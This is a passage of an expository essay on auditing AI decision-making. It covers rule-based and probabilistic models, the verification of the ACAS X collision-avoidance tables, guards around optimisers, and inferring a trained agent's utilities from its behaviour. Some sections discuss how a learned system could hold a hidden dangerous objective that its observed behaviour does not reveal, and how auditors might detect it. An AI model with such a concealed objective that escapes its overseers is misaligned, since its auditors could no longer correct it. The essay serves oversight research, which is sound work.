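Henrion, Breese and Horvitz defended numerical methods in the same year as Fox and Krause's paper. They found virtually no empirical evidence for the claim, made by supporters of rival schemes, that those schemes were closer to human reasoning, and they didn't think this was the right aim anyway. People use calculators because they are bad at mental arithmetic, and they need help with uncertain decisions for much the same reason. Fox and colleagues later admitted that the rule-based, Bayesian and other models of human decision-making they had tried simulated people's behaviour about equally well, which supports the view that rival schemes were no closer to human reasoning.

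But a supervisor can oversee a machine that thinks differently from her, as long as she can follow its reasoning. Henrion and colleagues agree that numbers alone aren't enough for this. They think the most important product of an analysis is insight into why one option is better and which assumptions matter most. They describe a Bayesian program that diagnosed acute abdominal pain correctly in over 90% of cases, compared with 65% to 80% for expert physicians. Enthusiasm for such programs still faded in the early 1970s, perhaps partly because their designers paid too little attention to the doctors who would use them.

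They make a numerical model readable by starting without numbers. An influence diagram shows which things affect which, and analysts can agree on its arrows before anyone assigns a probability. The drone's operator could object that the diagram has no arrow from motor temperature to motor fault without having an opinion about the 0.10. Fox and Krause also think getting the structure right matters at least as much as the values, so the two sides are close on this point.

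Researchers disagree about whether rules are as readable as they look. Engineers like rules partly because they can add or remove one without changing the rest. Henrion and colleagues call this a "myth of modularity" when the rules deal with uncertain beliefs. Suppose a drone has a rule that a hot motor suggests a fault. On a very hot day the weather may explain the temperature, so the suspicion should weaken. A probability model that includes the weather makes this adjustment automatically, but in a rule-based system someone has to think of the exception and write it in. A supervisor who reads the original rule won't see the mistake, because it lies in how the rule combines with the drone's other information.

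Rules can also imply a probability that nobody wrote down. MYCIN, an early expert system for bacterial infections, was built without asking experts how common each infection was. It therefore assumed that all infections were equally common when choosing treatments, although diseases can differ in prevalence by many orders of magnitude. An auditor could have challenged a written figure, but here she would first have had to notice that one was missing.

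### Proving what a rule-based agent will do

Fox kept working on symbolic methods for the rest of his career. Fox and Das (2000), in *Safe and Sound Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications*, applied them to managing patients safely. The Oxford System of Medicine also led to PROforma, a language for turning clinical guidelines into programs. Wyatt (2022), in *Recollections of John Fox*, counts 16 published studies, some of them randomised trials, in which PROforma systems showed clinical benefit. Wyatt was a friend writing a tribute, and he doesn't say how many studies found no benefit. Still, these results come from clinical use, with a clinician able to question the advice.

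Another advantage of rules, for machines that act alone, is that software can check them exhaustively. Much of this work uses BDI agents, whose programs represent beliefs, desires and intentions. Louise Dennis and colleagues developed Gwendolen, a programming language for these agents. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains how a checker can prove that a Gwendolen program has a stated property, such as that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. The checker examines the same code that the agent will run, before the agent is in use. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) notes that covering every possible execution of a real program is typically much slower than checking a simplified model of it.

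Engineers might prove that the drone returns whenever its agent believes a motor is faulty. Reading the program or flight-testing it could not give a supervisor the same assurance. But the proof only covers cases where the agent holds that belief. If the software adopts it only when the probability of a fault exceeds 0.50, the drone will fly on at 0.10 and may crash without violating the proven property.

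In *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives*, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) extend model checking to teams of people and drones that face dilemmas. In one example, a drone with a failing battery can crash into a full football stadium or climb into the path of a small passenger plane. Engineers write down the principles the team should follow, such as doing no harm, and the checker tests the model against them. When the model violates a principle, the checker produces a counterexample, a step-by-step run that ends in the violation. This is a faithful explanation, but Abeywickrama and colleagues intend it for the engineer, and an operator with thirty seconds might not have time to follow it. The checker also cannot establish that the engineers chose the right principles.

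Some rule-based agents also use numbers. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes a BDI agent that uses a probabilistic model while running to examine the consequences of its choices. Its rules determine which choices arise, and the probabilities help it decide between them.

### Arguments that people can contest

Recent work on argumentation puts more emphasis on letting supervisors challenge the system. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes that a language model generate arguments and a separate formal program determine which of them stand. People could then inspect and revise the arguments. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, would have a system present competing hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation. Both are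 research proposals, so whether they would improve people's decisions is still unknown. A language model could also produce a convincing argument from a false premise, and the formal program could process it correctly without detecting the error.

Many of these systems attach weights to the arguments, which avoids the drone's tie. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) cites uses of weighted arguments in detecting fraud and fake news. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, show how to find changes in the arguments' initial strengths that would produce a different ranking. The drone's operator could learn, for example, how much stronger the worry about the motor would have to be for returning to rank highest. That is useful, but she may well ask where the initial strengths came from and what they mean, as Fox and Krause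 asked about probabilities and utilities.

### Rules around an optimiser

Engineers can also use rules to limit what a numerical procedure may do. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object to designs that blend moral requirements and practical goals into one policy, because nobody can then tell which produced a given action. Their design, GRACE, separates the two. A moral module determines which types of action are permissible, based on explicit reasons. A decision-making module, which may be an optimiser of almost any kind, picks the most effective action within those limits, and a guard blocks anything outside them.

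They want a moral adviser, who may be a person or a committee, to comment on particular cases. The adviser says when an action was impermissible, why, and what the system should have done instead, and the system builds up its reasons from these comments. After a worrying flight, the drone's adviser might say that it should not have continued over a playground when its motor was suspect, because a crash could have killed children. They prefer this to a fixed list of rules because the list's writers would have to foresee every morally relevant situation.

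This makes the supervisor's job more manageable. She can see which options the rules removed and why. If they removed "continue", she can see from the table that this lowered expected utility by ten points. The figure of −500 also matters less if the rules already deal with the worst crashes. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations, one with reinforcement learning and one with language models, but leave a fuller empirical evaluation for later.

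They also acknowledge that it is hard to say whether an action is of a permitted type when its results are uncertain. No flight is certain to satisfy "do not crash", so the rule has to allow some level of risk, and the guard needs an estimate of that risk. If the guard uses the optimiser's estimate of 0.02 when the true chance of a fault is 0.20, the optimiser will choose to continue and a guard with a limit of 0.05 will allow it. Engineers could reduce this danger by giving the guard its own motor sensor.

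## How is a written-out decision model audited?

An operator who would put a crash at −650 can work out that the drone should return. An auditor needs a sensitivity analysis, which finds how far each number in the table could move before the choice changed. Continuing scores 100 − 600p, where p is the chance of a fault, and returning scores 30, so the two options tie when p is 70/600, or about 0.117. Similar arithmetic shows where the choice would change for each of the other numbers, if the rest stay as they are.

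| Input | Value in the table | The drone should return if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a motor fault | 0.10 | above 0.117 |
| Utility of a crash | −500 | below −600 |
| Utility of a completed inspection | 100 | below 88.9 |
| Utility of returning | 30 | above 40 |

An auditor can't rank these flip points by percentage change, because the zero on a utility scale is arbitrary. A flip point matters if it lies within the range of values that people consider reasonable. If the maintenance records fit any fault rate from 0.05 to 0.15, they don't settle whether the drone should continue, and telling 0.10 from 0.117 with much confidence would take well over a thousand flights. If the engineers would defend any utility from −450 to −550 for a crash, their disagreement doesn't by itself change the decision.

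An auditor who varies one number at a time will miss changes that alter the choice only in combination. Continuing scores 34 with a fault probability of 0.11 and 35 with a crash utility of −550, so neither change alone alters the drone's choice. With both changes, continuing scores 28.5, and the drone should return.

Sensitivity analysis takes little effort and shows people which figures deserve more work, but it can vary only what the table contains. Suppose the drone could also hover and test its motors, and that the test lowered its score by 5 points but detected every faulty motor. The drone would then average 88 points, compared with 93 for an operator who recognises every faulty motor without a test. That is more than twice the score of the best option in the table, but people could not discover the option of testing by adjusting the existing numbers.

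The table can also leave out outcomes. If there is a 0.02 chance that wind will bring the drone down whatever the state of its motors, continuing scores 0.98 × 40 + 0.02 × (−500) = 29.2, and the drone should return if that would keep it out of the wind. The structure of the model can also be wrong. The table treats the flight as one choice, but if a failing motor gets louder before it stops, the drone could fly to the next pylon, check the motor noise and decide again.

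An auditor needs evidence from outside the model to find omissions like these. A well-documented example comes from aviation, where engineers collect such evidence for a system that chooses by expected cost and whose calculations are far too large to read.

### Why ACAS X replaced a set of rules

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its main version is meant to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry. The US Congress mandated TCAS after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed a total of 226 people (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*).

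TCAS follows rules. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, it models a climb and a descent, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the mildest instruction in that direction that gives enough separation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots respond.

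Those steps are easy to explain, but the full TCAS logic contains many more rules for noisy sensors, slow pilots and unusual encounters. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, report that the justification for some rules had been lost, and that engineers who corrected one part of the logic found unexpected effects in others. An auditor could therefore read every line of the logic without learning why some lines were there or what removing them would do.

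Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) note in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that the latest version of TCAS had taken nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes. More than 80% of recorded alerts came during normal operations, and about half came when one aircraft was deliberately passing 500 feet above another in good visibility. A 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, had shown that the TCAS rules worked poorly when a pilot did the opposite of what was expected.

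The 2010 report proposed instead that engineers write down how aircraft and pilots behave and how bad each outcome is, and that a computer derive the best logic from that. Kochenderfer and colleagues warned that an engineer might not be able to understand the resulting logic directly. The safety community would then have to be satisfied that the method of generating it was sound.

### From costs to a table

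ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. For climb and descend advisories, the state consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. The model uses costs, which are utilities with the sign reversed, so the best action has the lowest expected cost.

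Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* lists the costs used in a prototype collision avoidance system. A near-collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, costs 1. Issuing an advisory costs 0.01, and so does reversing its direction. Strengthening an advisory to a steeper climb or descent costs 0.009. Each second without an alert earns a reward of one millionth, so that the system stops alerting once the danger is over.

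People can disagree with these numbers, as they can with the drone's −500. If we ignore later changes to the advisory, the numbers imply that an alert is worth issuing when it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point.

The computer then fills in a table of expected costs by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards:

J_k(s,a) = C(s,a) + Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) · min_a′ J_{k−1}(s′,a′)

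Here k is the number of one-second steps left, C(s,a) is the immediate cost of advisory a in state s, and T(s,a,s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. The last term assumes that the system will choose the advisory with the lowest expected cost at every later step. Suppose a near-collision costs 1 and issuing an advisory costs 0.01. In some state, silence leads to a near-collision with probability 0.05, and advising a descent lowers this to 0.02. The expected cost is 0.05 for silence and 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 for the advisory, so the advisory is better. The computer records both figures and uses 0.03 as the cost of reaching that state when it calculates the costs for one second earlier.

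According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, an adequate model may need 10 million states, yet a desktop computer could fill the table in about ten minutes. The encounters it covers could unfold in more ways than there are particles in the universe. The table is too large to check by reading, so engineers plot slices of it, with time on one axis, relative altitude on the other and a colour for each advisory. One plot surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. It showed that when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the best action can be to delay the alert, because in a few seconds it will be clearer which aircraft will end up higher.

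In flight, the system's imperfect sensors can't determine the exact state. The system therefore keeps a set of possible states, each with a probability, and averages the costs in the table using those probabilities as weights. Suppose the other aircraft has a 0.6 chance of being slightly above and a 0.4 chance of being slightly below. If descending costs 0.02 when the other aircraft is above and 0.30 when it is below, its weighted cost is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.132. If climbing has the same two costs reversed, its weighted cost is 0.188. If waiting costs 0.10 either way, the system waits. It repeats the calculation every second.

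The stored costs also show how close a decision was. In one simulated encounter that Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer describe, advising a descent had an expected cost of 0.044, compared with 0.046 for giving no advice and 0.055 for advising a climb. The system advised a descent and the aircraft passed safely. TCAS gave the same advice six seconds later, too late to prevent a near-collision.

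The table doesn't account for everything the system does. Katz and colleagues explain that the system adds penalties during the flight, for instance to discourage descents near the ground. When several aircraft are close, it finds each advisory's lowest expected utility against any one of them, then picks the advisory for which that value is highest. This rule differs from maximising a single expected utility, and an auditor who examined only the table would miss it.

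### Modelling the pilot

The pilot has to carry out an ACAS X advisory, so the chance that it works depends on how quickly the pilot responds. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer include this response delay in the model's transition probabilities. After a first advisory, the simulated pilot has a one-in-six chance of responding each second, which gives an average delay of five seconds. After a later change of advisory, the chance is one in four, for an average delay of three seconds. The system tracks the aircraft's vertical speed and uses it to update its estimate of whether the pilot is complying.

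They also tested what happens when this part of the model is wrong, using half a million simulated encounters. One version of the table assumed that every pilot responds to a first advisory after exactly five seconds. It did well when pilots did so, but near-collisions were 142% more frequent when delays varied as described above. A table built for variable delays did slightly better, if anything, when every pilot took exactly five seconds. With variable delays, even the table that assumed a five-second response led to about half as many near-collisions as TCAS.

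This extends sensitivity analysis to the structure of a model. An auditor of the drone could do something similar by computing a policy that assumes motors fail without warning, then simulating flights in which the motors get louder before they fail.

### Tuning the costs

Early versions of ACAS X were safer than TCAS but gave advice that pilots would have found confusing. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson describe fifteen months of work on this problem, in which the team went through nine rounds of changing the costs, computing a new table and testing it. They measured safety in millions of simulated encounters. They measured disruption by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters that had set off TCAS alerts around busy airports. They also examined hundreds of encounters individually and flew with the logic in a simulator.

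The first table produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. Early tables also issued climb or descend instructions too often when a milder instruction would have been enough. The team raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one.

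| Compared with TCAS | First table | Ninth table |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | Nearly five times as many | About two thirds fewer |
| Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive climb and descend advisories | More | 28% fewer |

The final table also at least halved the total number of alerts. The chance of a near-collision was 1.48% of what it would be with no system, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. But strengthened advisories rose by 6%, because ACAS X starts with mild advice and sometimes has to follow it with something stronger.

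These results show that the team could get the behaviour it wanted by changing costs, but it is less clear whether those costs still express anyone's values. Taken literally, an infinite cost for a second reversal means that a guaranteed near-collision would be preferable to reversing again. It also breaks one of the conditions behind the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, since no gamble between a perfect outcome and an infinitely bad one can be exactly as good as an outcome in between. The team needn't have believed any of this, since the infinite cost was a convenient way to prohibit a second reversal.

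Tuning can change what even an ordinary penalty represents. If the model exaggerates how erratically other aircraft fly, the table will contain too many alerts, and the team can reduce them by raising the penalty for alerts. The new penalty then compensates for the model's error about how aircraft fly and is a poor measure of how much anyone minds an alert.

von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, found a similar effect when they kept the costs of an earlier version of ACAS X but divided altitudes and vertical speeds into finer steps. They expected a safer system. The new tables did achieve a better total score, but they did so by issuing fewer alerts and accepting more near-collisions. The same costs had led to a different balance between safety and disruption because the grid had changed.

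An auditor who wants to know what the designers valued should look at the targets they tuned towards. For ACAS X these were public measures, such as the risk of a near-collision and the rate of disruptive alerts, and the team required it to do at least as well as TCAS on all of them. People can argue about such targets without knowing how ACAS X's table works. But TCAS's balance between safety and disruption came from decades of rules, some of which nobody could justify any more, so matching TCAS doesn't show that ACAS X has the right balance.

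Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suggest starting from the targets and having a program search for costs that meet them. For every target they tried, their program either found a suitable cost table or proved that none existed. The costs are then just settings for meeting the targets, so nobody has to defend them as value judgments.

### Simulated encounters and stress tests

Real near-collisions are too rare to measure safety directly, so the safety figures for ACAS X depend on simulation. Engineers extracted encounters from nine months of US radar data and fitted a statistical model to them. The model generates an initial situation and moves both aircraft forward second by second, preserving patterns in the data such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. Engineers run the same simulated encounters with and without ACAS X to estimate how much of the risk it removes.

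Katz and colleagues point out that if a near-collision has a probability of one in a billion, a reliable estimate needs billions of simulation runs. Engineers can reduce the number by generating dangerous encounters more often than they occur in reality and then correcting the estimate for the difference. Its accuracy still depends on the encounter model, which may not represent new kinds of aircraft for which there is little data.

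Replaying recorded encounters is a good way to find what a model has left out. In the tests that Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012, ACAS X reduced alerts overall, but for aircraft approaching parallel runways it issued 2,783 more than TCAS, an increase of over a third. The designers hadn't included such approaches in their model, because aircraft on them fly close together on purpose and are at little risk unless someone makes a mistake. Varying the costs in the model would not have revealed this omission. The team later developed a separate table for these approaches.

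Simulations that represent ordinary traffic may not include the worst cases. Engineers have long stress-tested collision avoidance by exaggerating vertical speeds, accelerations and other features of an encounter, but they can't think of every dangerous combination. Adaptive stress testing automates the search, using reinforcement learning to look for the most likely sequences of events that end in failure. Katz and colleagues list collision avoidance among its first applications. The method can find failures that people would have missed, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

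### Checking every state of the model

Probabilistic verification calculates the chance of an event from every state in a model, so its results don't depend on which encounters a simulation happens to produce. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou applied it to their reconstruction of the earlier version of ACAS X. For encounters that began 40 seconds before the aircraft would meet, the highest chance of a near-collision from any starting point was about 7 in 10,000. When they assumed that the pilot always responded immediately, this fell to about 2 in 100 million, some 30,000 times lower. Nearly all of the risk in the first case therefore came from pilots who responded late or not at all.

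The researchers also looked for near-collisions that could happen even when the pilot responded promptly. In the most likely kind, the other aircraft began to climb faster, then slowed its climb just as ACAS X advised the pilot of its own aircraft to descend. They were encouraged that this required such precise timing.

Another check was for situations in which the system gave no advisory even though a near-collision was likely. This could happen in the last 12 seconds or so if the two aircraft were level and less than 100 feet apart in altitude. The chance of getting into such a situation was at most 0.3% from any starting point, because the system would normally have acted earlier.

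Their most interesting finding for an auditor may be a possible loophole in the costs. The system sometimes issued an advisory, withdrew it and then issued the opposite one a second later. The designers had assigned a high cost to direct reversals, but withdrawing an advisory and issuing a new one cost less. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suggest this as a possible cause but have not confirmed it. A reader who saw only the list of costs would probably conclude that the designers had discouraged sudden changes of direction.

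This method covers every state, but it assumes the model's probabilities are correct. If real aircraft move differently from the simulated ones, the calculated chances will be wrong.

### Proofs compared with the table

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) uses a method that doesn't need those probabilities. For each advisory, the researchers worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near-collision. For example, a pilot told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute will fly at or above a path that curves upwards and then becomes straight. The advisory is safe if the other aircraft stays more than 100 feet below that path whenever it is within 500 feet horizontally. The researchers proved this with a theorem prover, software that checks each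 step of a mathematical argument.

They then compared the safe regions with the advisory that the ACAS X table gave at each of its 648,591,384,375 grid points. Assuming that pilots took three seconds to respond, at 97.7% of the points either the table's advisory was safe or no advisory could have helped. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, a different advisory would have been provably safe. The proportions were almost the same when they assumed an immediate response.

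In one of these counterexamples, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet above it and descending just as fast. If both continued, they would pass each other's altitude well before they met horizontally. The table advises the first pilot to stop climbing, which leads to a near-collision about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced the problem largely to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and the development team began to improve that part of the system. In another counterexample, one aircraft is descending from 1,000 feet above a second and is only 150 feet away horizontally. The table gives no advisory, and if the pilot below climbs during the next second, even the steepest available descent will come too late.

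The 2.3% figure is not an accident rate, because the grid has more points in dangerous areas, which most flights never come near. The analysis also judged each advisory as if the pilot would follow it indefinitely, whereas ACAS X would often have corrected it a few seconds later. On the other hand, Jeannin and colleagues assumed that both aircraft's positions were known exactly and that neither aircraft would turn. They checked the table only at its grid points, but between those points the system can choose an advisory that isn't the best at any neighbouring point. They also left out the penalties that the system adds in flight.

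The proofs rest on different assumptions from probabilistic verification, which is a good reason to use both. A fault in the statistical model of other aircraft would affect both the table and the calculated probabilities, but not the proofs. The probabilistic method can estimate how likely a dangerous encounter is, which the proofs can't show.

Besides using the safe regions to test the table, Jeannin and colleagues considered adding them to the system as a final check that would replace an unsafe advisory with a provably safe one. This resembles the guard that Jahn and colleagues proposed for an optimiser, but here the limit comes from geometry rather than moral reasons.

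### Shrinking the table for unmanned aircraft

The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also advise turns. Its tables for turning take up several gigabytes, which is a lot for the computer on a small aircraft, so researchers have looked for ways to compress them. After any compression, the evidence about the original tables may no longer apply.

One approach is to train neural networks to imitate the table. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks in a widely used set with the table. The networks agreed with it in 92% to 99% of states where it gave no advisory, but in only 57% to 70% of states where it advised a turn. An overall average would hide this gap, since most states need no advisory. Results for the table therefore can't be assumed to hold for the networks. The comparison doesn't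 measure how often a network would cause a near-collision, because it counts any difference as an error, including a gentle left turn in place of a sharp one.

Auditors can test the networks separately. Katz and colleagues describe software that can check, for instance, whether a network will always recommend climbing when both aircraft are flying level and the other is below. A network could pass that test and still fail in a situation that nobody had written a test for.

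In a preprint, Boniol and colleagues propose binary decision diagrams, which reach an advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state and store any repeated part of the sequence only once. The diagrams give the same advisory as the table at every grid point. The researchers also verified that each state leads to exactly one advisory.

Even when the diagrams reproduce the decisions exactly, they leave out the costs. They would record that a descent was best but not that its cost was 0.044 against 0.046 for silence, so a supervisor could no longer see how close the decision was. The system also could not average the costs over several possible states when its sensors are uncertain.

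### How regulators could approve a table nobody can read

Katz and colleagues describe the steps from these tests to approval. Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, develop the requirements through committees that include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. The designers regularly present safety and alerting results to the committees, and other groups often evaluate the system independently. The published standard for ACAS X contains code as well as performance requirements. Regulators then specify how manufacturers must build and install the equipment, and what training pilots and controllers need.

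Flight tests provided evidence that could not be obtained from simulations. The development team flew 279 scripted encounters and used the results to correct both ACAS X and its simulation tools. In a later evaluation, pilots used ACAS X in ordinary operations across the United States for nine months, which revealed further problems with its traffic alerts and its tracking of other aircraft. After approval, regulators and researchers continue to look for faults by collecting the records that TCAS and ACAS X broadcast whenever they issue an advisory to manoeuvre.

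These audits were possible because people could read what went into the table and measure what came out of it. The states, probabilities and costs are written down, so another group can reconstruct the calculation, as von Essen and Giannakopoulou did. The table has a finite number of entries, so Jeannin and colleagues could check every grid point. Everyone agrees on what a near-collision is, and the committees could compare the results with those of TCAS. The drone's operators could adopt much of this approach, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a bad flight.

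The auditing of ACAS X was only partly independent. The system's developers did much of the testing themselves. Jeannin and colleagues worked closely with the development team, and the US Federal Aviation Administration funded both their work and the system's development. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou worked at NASA, but access restrictions forced them to analyse an older version. Several people who wrote the 2025 review had helped to develop ACAS X. Close cooperation meant that counterexamples quickly reached people who could fix the table, but it also means that outsiders have checked less of the final system than the number of studies might suggest.

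Even a thorough audit measures a system against requirements people chose. In January 2025, for example, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS performed as intended and that the accident shows the need for a helicopter version of ACAS X.

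## What can be audited when the utilities were learned?

The auditors of ACAS X could dispute the penalty for a near-collision because someone had written it down. A trained system may contain no such figure. If a drone that learned to fly inspections from experience continues a flight when it could have returned, an auditor who can't read its utilities may try to infer them from its behaviour.

An auditor can't tell from a single flight whether the drone continued because it assigned a low probability to a motor fault or a small penalty to a crash. It would continue with a fault probability of 0.10 and a crash utility of −500, because continuing would score 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × (−500) = 40 and returning would score 30. It would also continue with a fault probability of 0.05 and a crash utility of −1,000, because continuing would then score 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = 45.

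Further choices could distinguish these two possibilities. If returning were worth 42, a drone with the first pair of numbers would return and a drone with the second would continue. But no amount of flights like this can determine both numbers unless the auditor assumes something about the utilities in advance.

### Beliefs that no choice can reveal

The difficulty arises when the utility of an outcome may depend on the state of the world. Choose any positive number k(s) for each state s. Multiply each state's probability by k(s), then divide the results by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1. Finally, divide every utility in state s by k(s). If the probabilities don't depend on the action, the new expected utility of action a is

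Σₛ [P(s)·k(s)/Z] · [u(a,s)/k(s)] = EU(a)/Z

The k(s) cancel, and every action's score is divided by the same Z, so the ranking of actions stays the same. For the drone, setting k to 5/9 for sound motors and 5 for a fault gives this table:

| | No fault (0.50) | Motor fault (0.50) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 180 | −100 | 40 |
| Return | 54 | 6 | 30 |

A drone with this table assigns a 50% probability to a fault, yet it makes the same choices as the original. This holds no matter how many other actions the auditor offers, as long as their utilities are rescaled in the same way. The two drones would also respond the same way to new evidence about the motor.

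The difference matters when someone tries to correct the drone. Suppose an auditor infers the second table, sees from the maintenance log that only one motor in ten is faulty, and has the engineers change the probability but not the utilities. The drone would then turn back only if the chance of a fault was above 54%, whereas with the original utilities it would turn back at anything above 11.7%.

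Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives a human example. A man is paralysed, and his wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it would then be worth three times as much to her, the same indifference implies that she thinks he has a 75% chance.

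Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from choices. It gets a unique answer by assuming that utilities are state-independent, meaning that an outcome is worth the same in every state. That assumption rules out the second table, where returning is worth 54 in one state and 6 in the other. One of Savage's axioms, P3, concerns state-independence, and *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains the axiom as requiring that learning which event has occurred never changes the order of preference among consequences.

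However, as Tsakas points out, axioms like P3 guarantee only that some state-independent utilities fit the choices, and the choices can't show that these are the true utilities. *The shape of incomplete preferences* calls the attribution of such utilities "ultimately arbitrary and untestable". Savage told the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious but that he would live with it until something better came along. For the drone, assuming state independence is convenient but not obviously correct, since its owner might value a return more if a motor turned out to be faulty.

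Tsakas's solution is to ask about something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband received either a new drug or a placebo. If his wife cares only about whether he recovers, her bets about which he received reveal how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Her belief about his recovery can be calculated from these answers, as long as the drug affects his chances. An auditor could try using the factory that made the drone's motor as a proxy, but would have to assume that the drone's utilities don't depend on which factory it was.

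### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Researchers have mostly used it to learn what people want, but an auditor could apply it to a machine. In early algorithms from 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal and looked for the rewards under which it beat the alternatives by the widest margin. They needed a rule for choosing among reward functions because more than one can fit the same behaviour. For example, if every action earns a reward of zero, all behaviour is optimal.

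Reward functions can also differ without changing which policy is best. In 1999 Ng and others proved this for potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ can be almost any function of the state. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the drone gains 20 points on reaching each pylon and loses 20 on leaving it. The points cancel, so nobody could detect them by watching the drone fly.

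*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much an observer with unlimited data could learn about the rewards.

| What the observer sees | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change in the rewards that leaves the same actions best |
| Actions with random errors, which are rarer when they cost more | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible results |
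| Preferences between lotteries over whole histories | The scale, some potential shaping, and rewards in situations that never arise |
| Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, with similar random errors | Only rewards for impossible events |

Errors help because their frequency shows how much is at stake in a choice. But the results for noisy data depend on knowing the errors' exact pattern.

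An action's average reward can hide a dangerous objective, because different rewards for its possible results can produce the same average. The original drone's reward for continuing averages 40. A drone that earned nothing for a completed inspection and +400 for a crash would also average 40, and the two would behave identically while one motor in ten was faulty. If one motor in five were faulty, the original drone's average for continuing would fall to −20 and it would turn back, while the other's would rise to 80 and it would fly on.

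Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, many kinds of data leave those rewards essentially unconstrained wherever a new environment differs from the old one. This ambiguity is often harmless if people only want the best policy for the environment they observed, but an audit usually has to cover new conditions. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments, which for the drone means testing it at more than one fault rate.

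Even this may not be enough if the observer doesn't know how the system turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the mechanism that does this a planner, and show that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely. For example, a drone that penalises crashes and always picks the action with the highest expected reward behaves identically, at every fault rate, to a drone that has the opposite reward function and always picks the action with the lowest.

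Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject the double as needlessly complicated, because it only reverses the sign of the rational drone's rewards and planner and so is about as simple. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as a planner that ignores rewards and just produces the observed behaviour. The argument is partly informal, since simplicity depends on the language of the description.

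The double is implausible, but the reason for dismissing it has to come from outside the observed behaviour. For people, Armstrong and Mindermann think it comes from shared assumptions about what is reasonable. For a machine, knowing how it was trained can help. If engineers trained the drone by rewarding completed inspections, it is more plausible that it learned to value them than that it learned to assign them negative utility and choose badly.

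Auditors can also report how ambiguous the inferred rewards are. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models and produces a probability distribution over reward functions. A wide distribution means that many objectives fit the model's behaviour. The method still assumes a particular link between rewards and choices, so the distribution's width doesn't reflect Armstrong and Mindermann's doubt about the planner.

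### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

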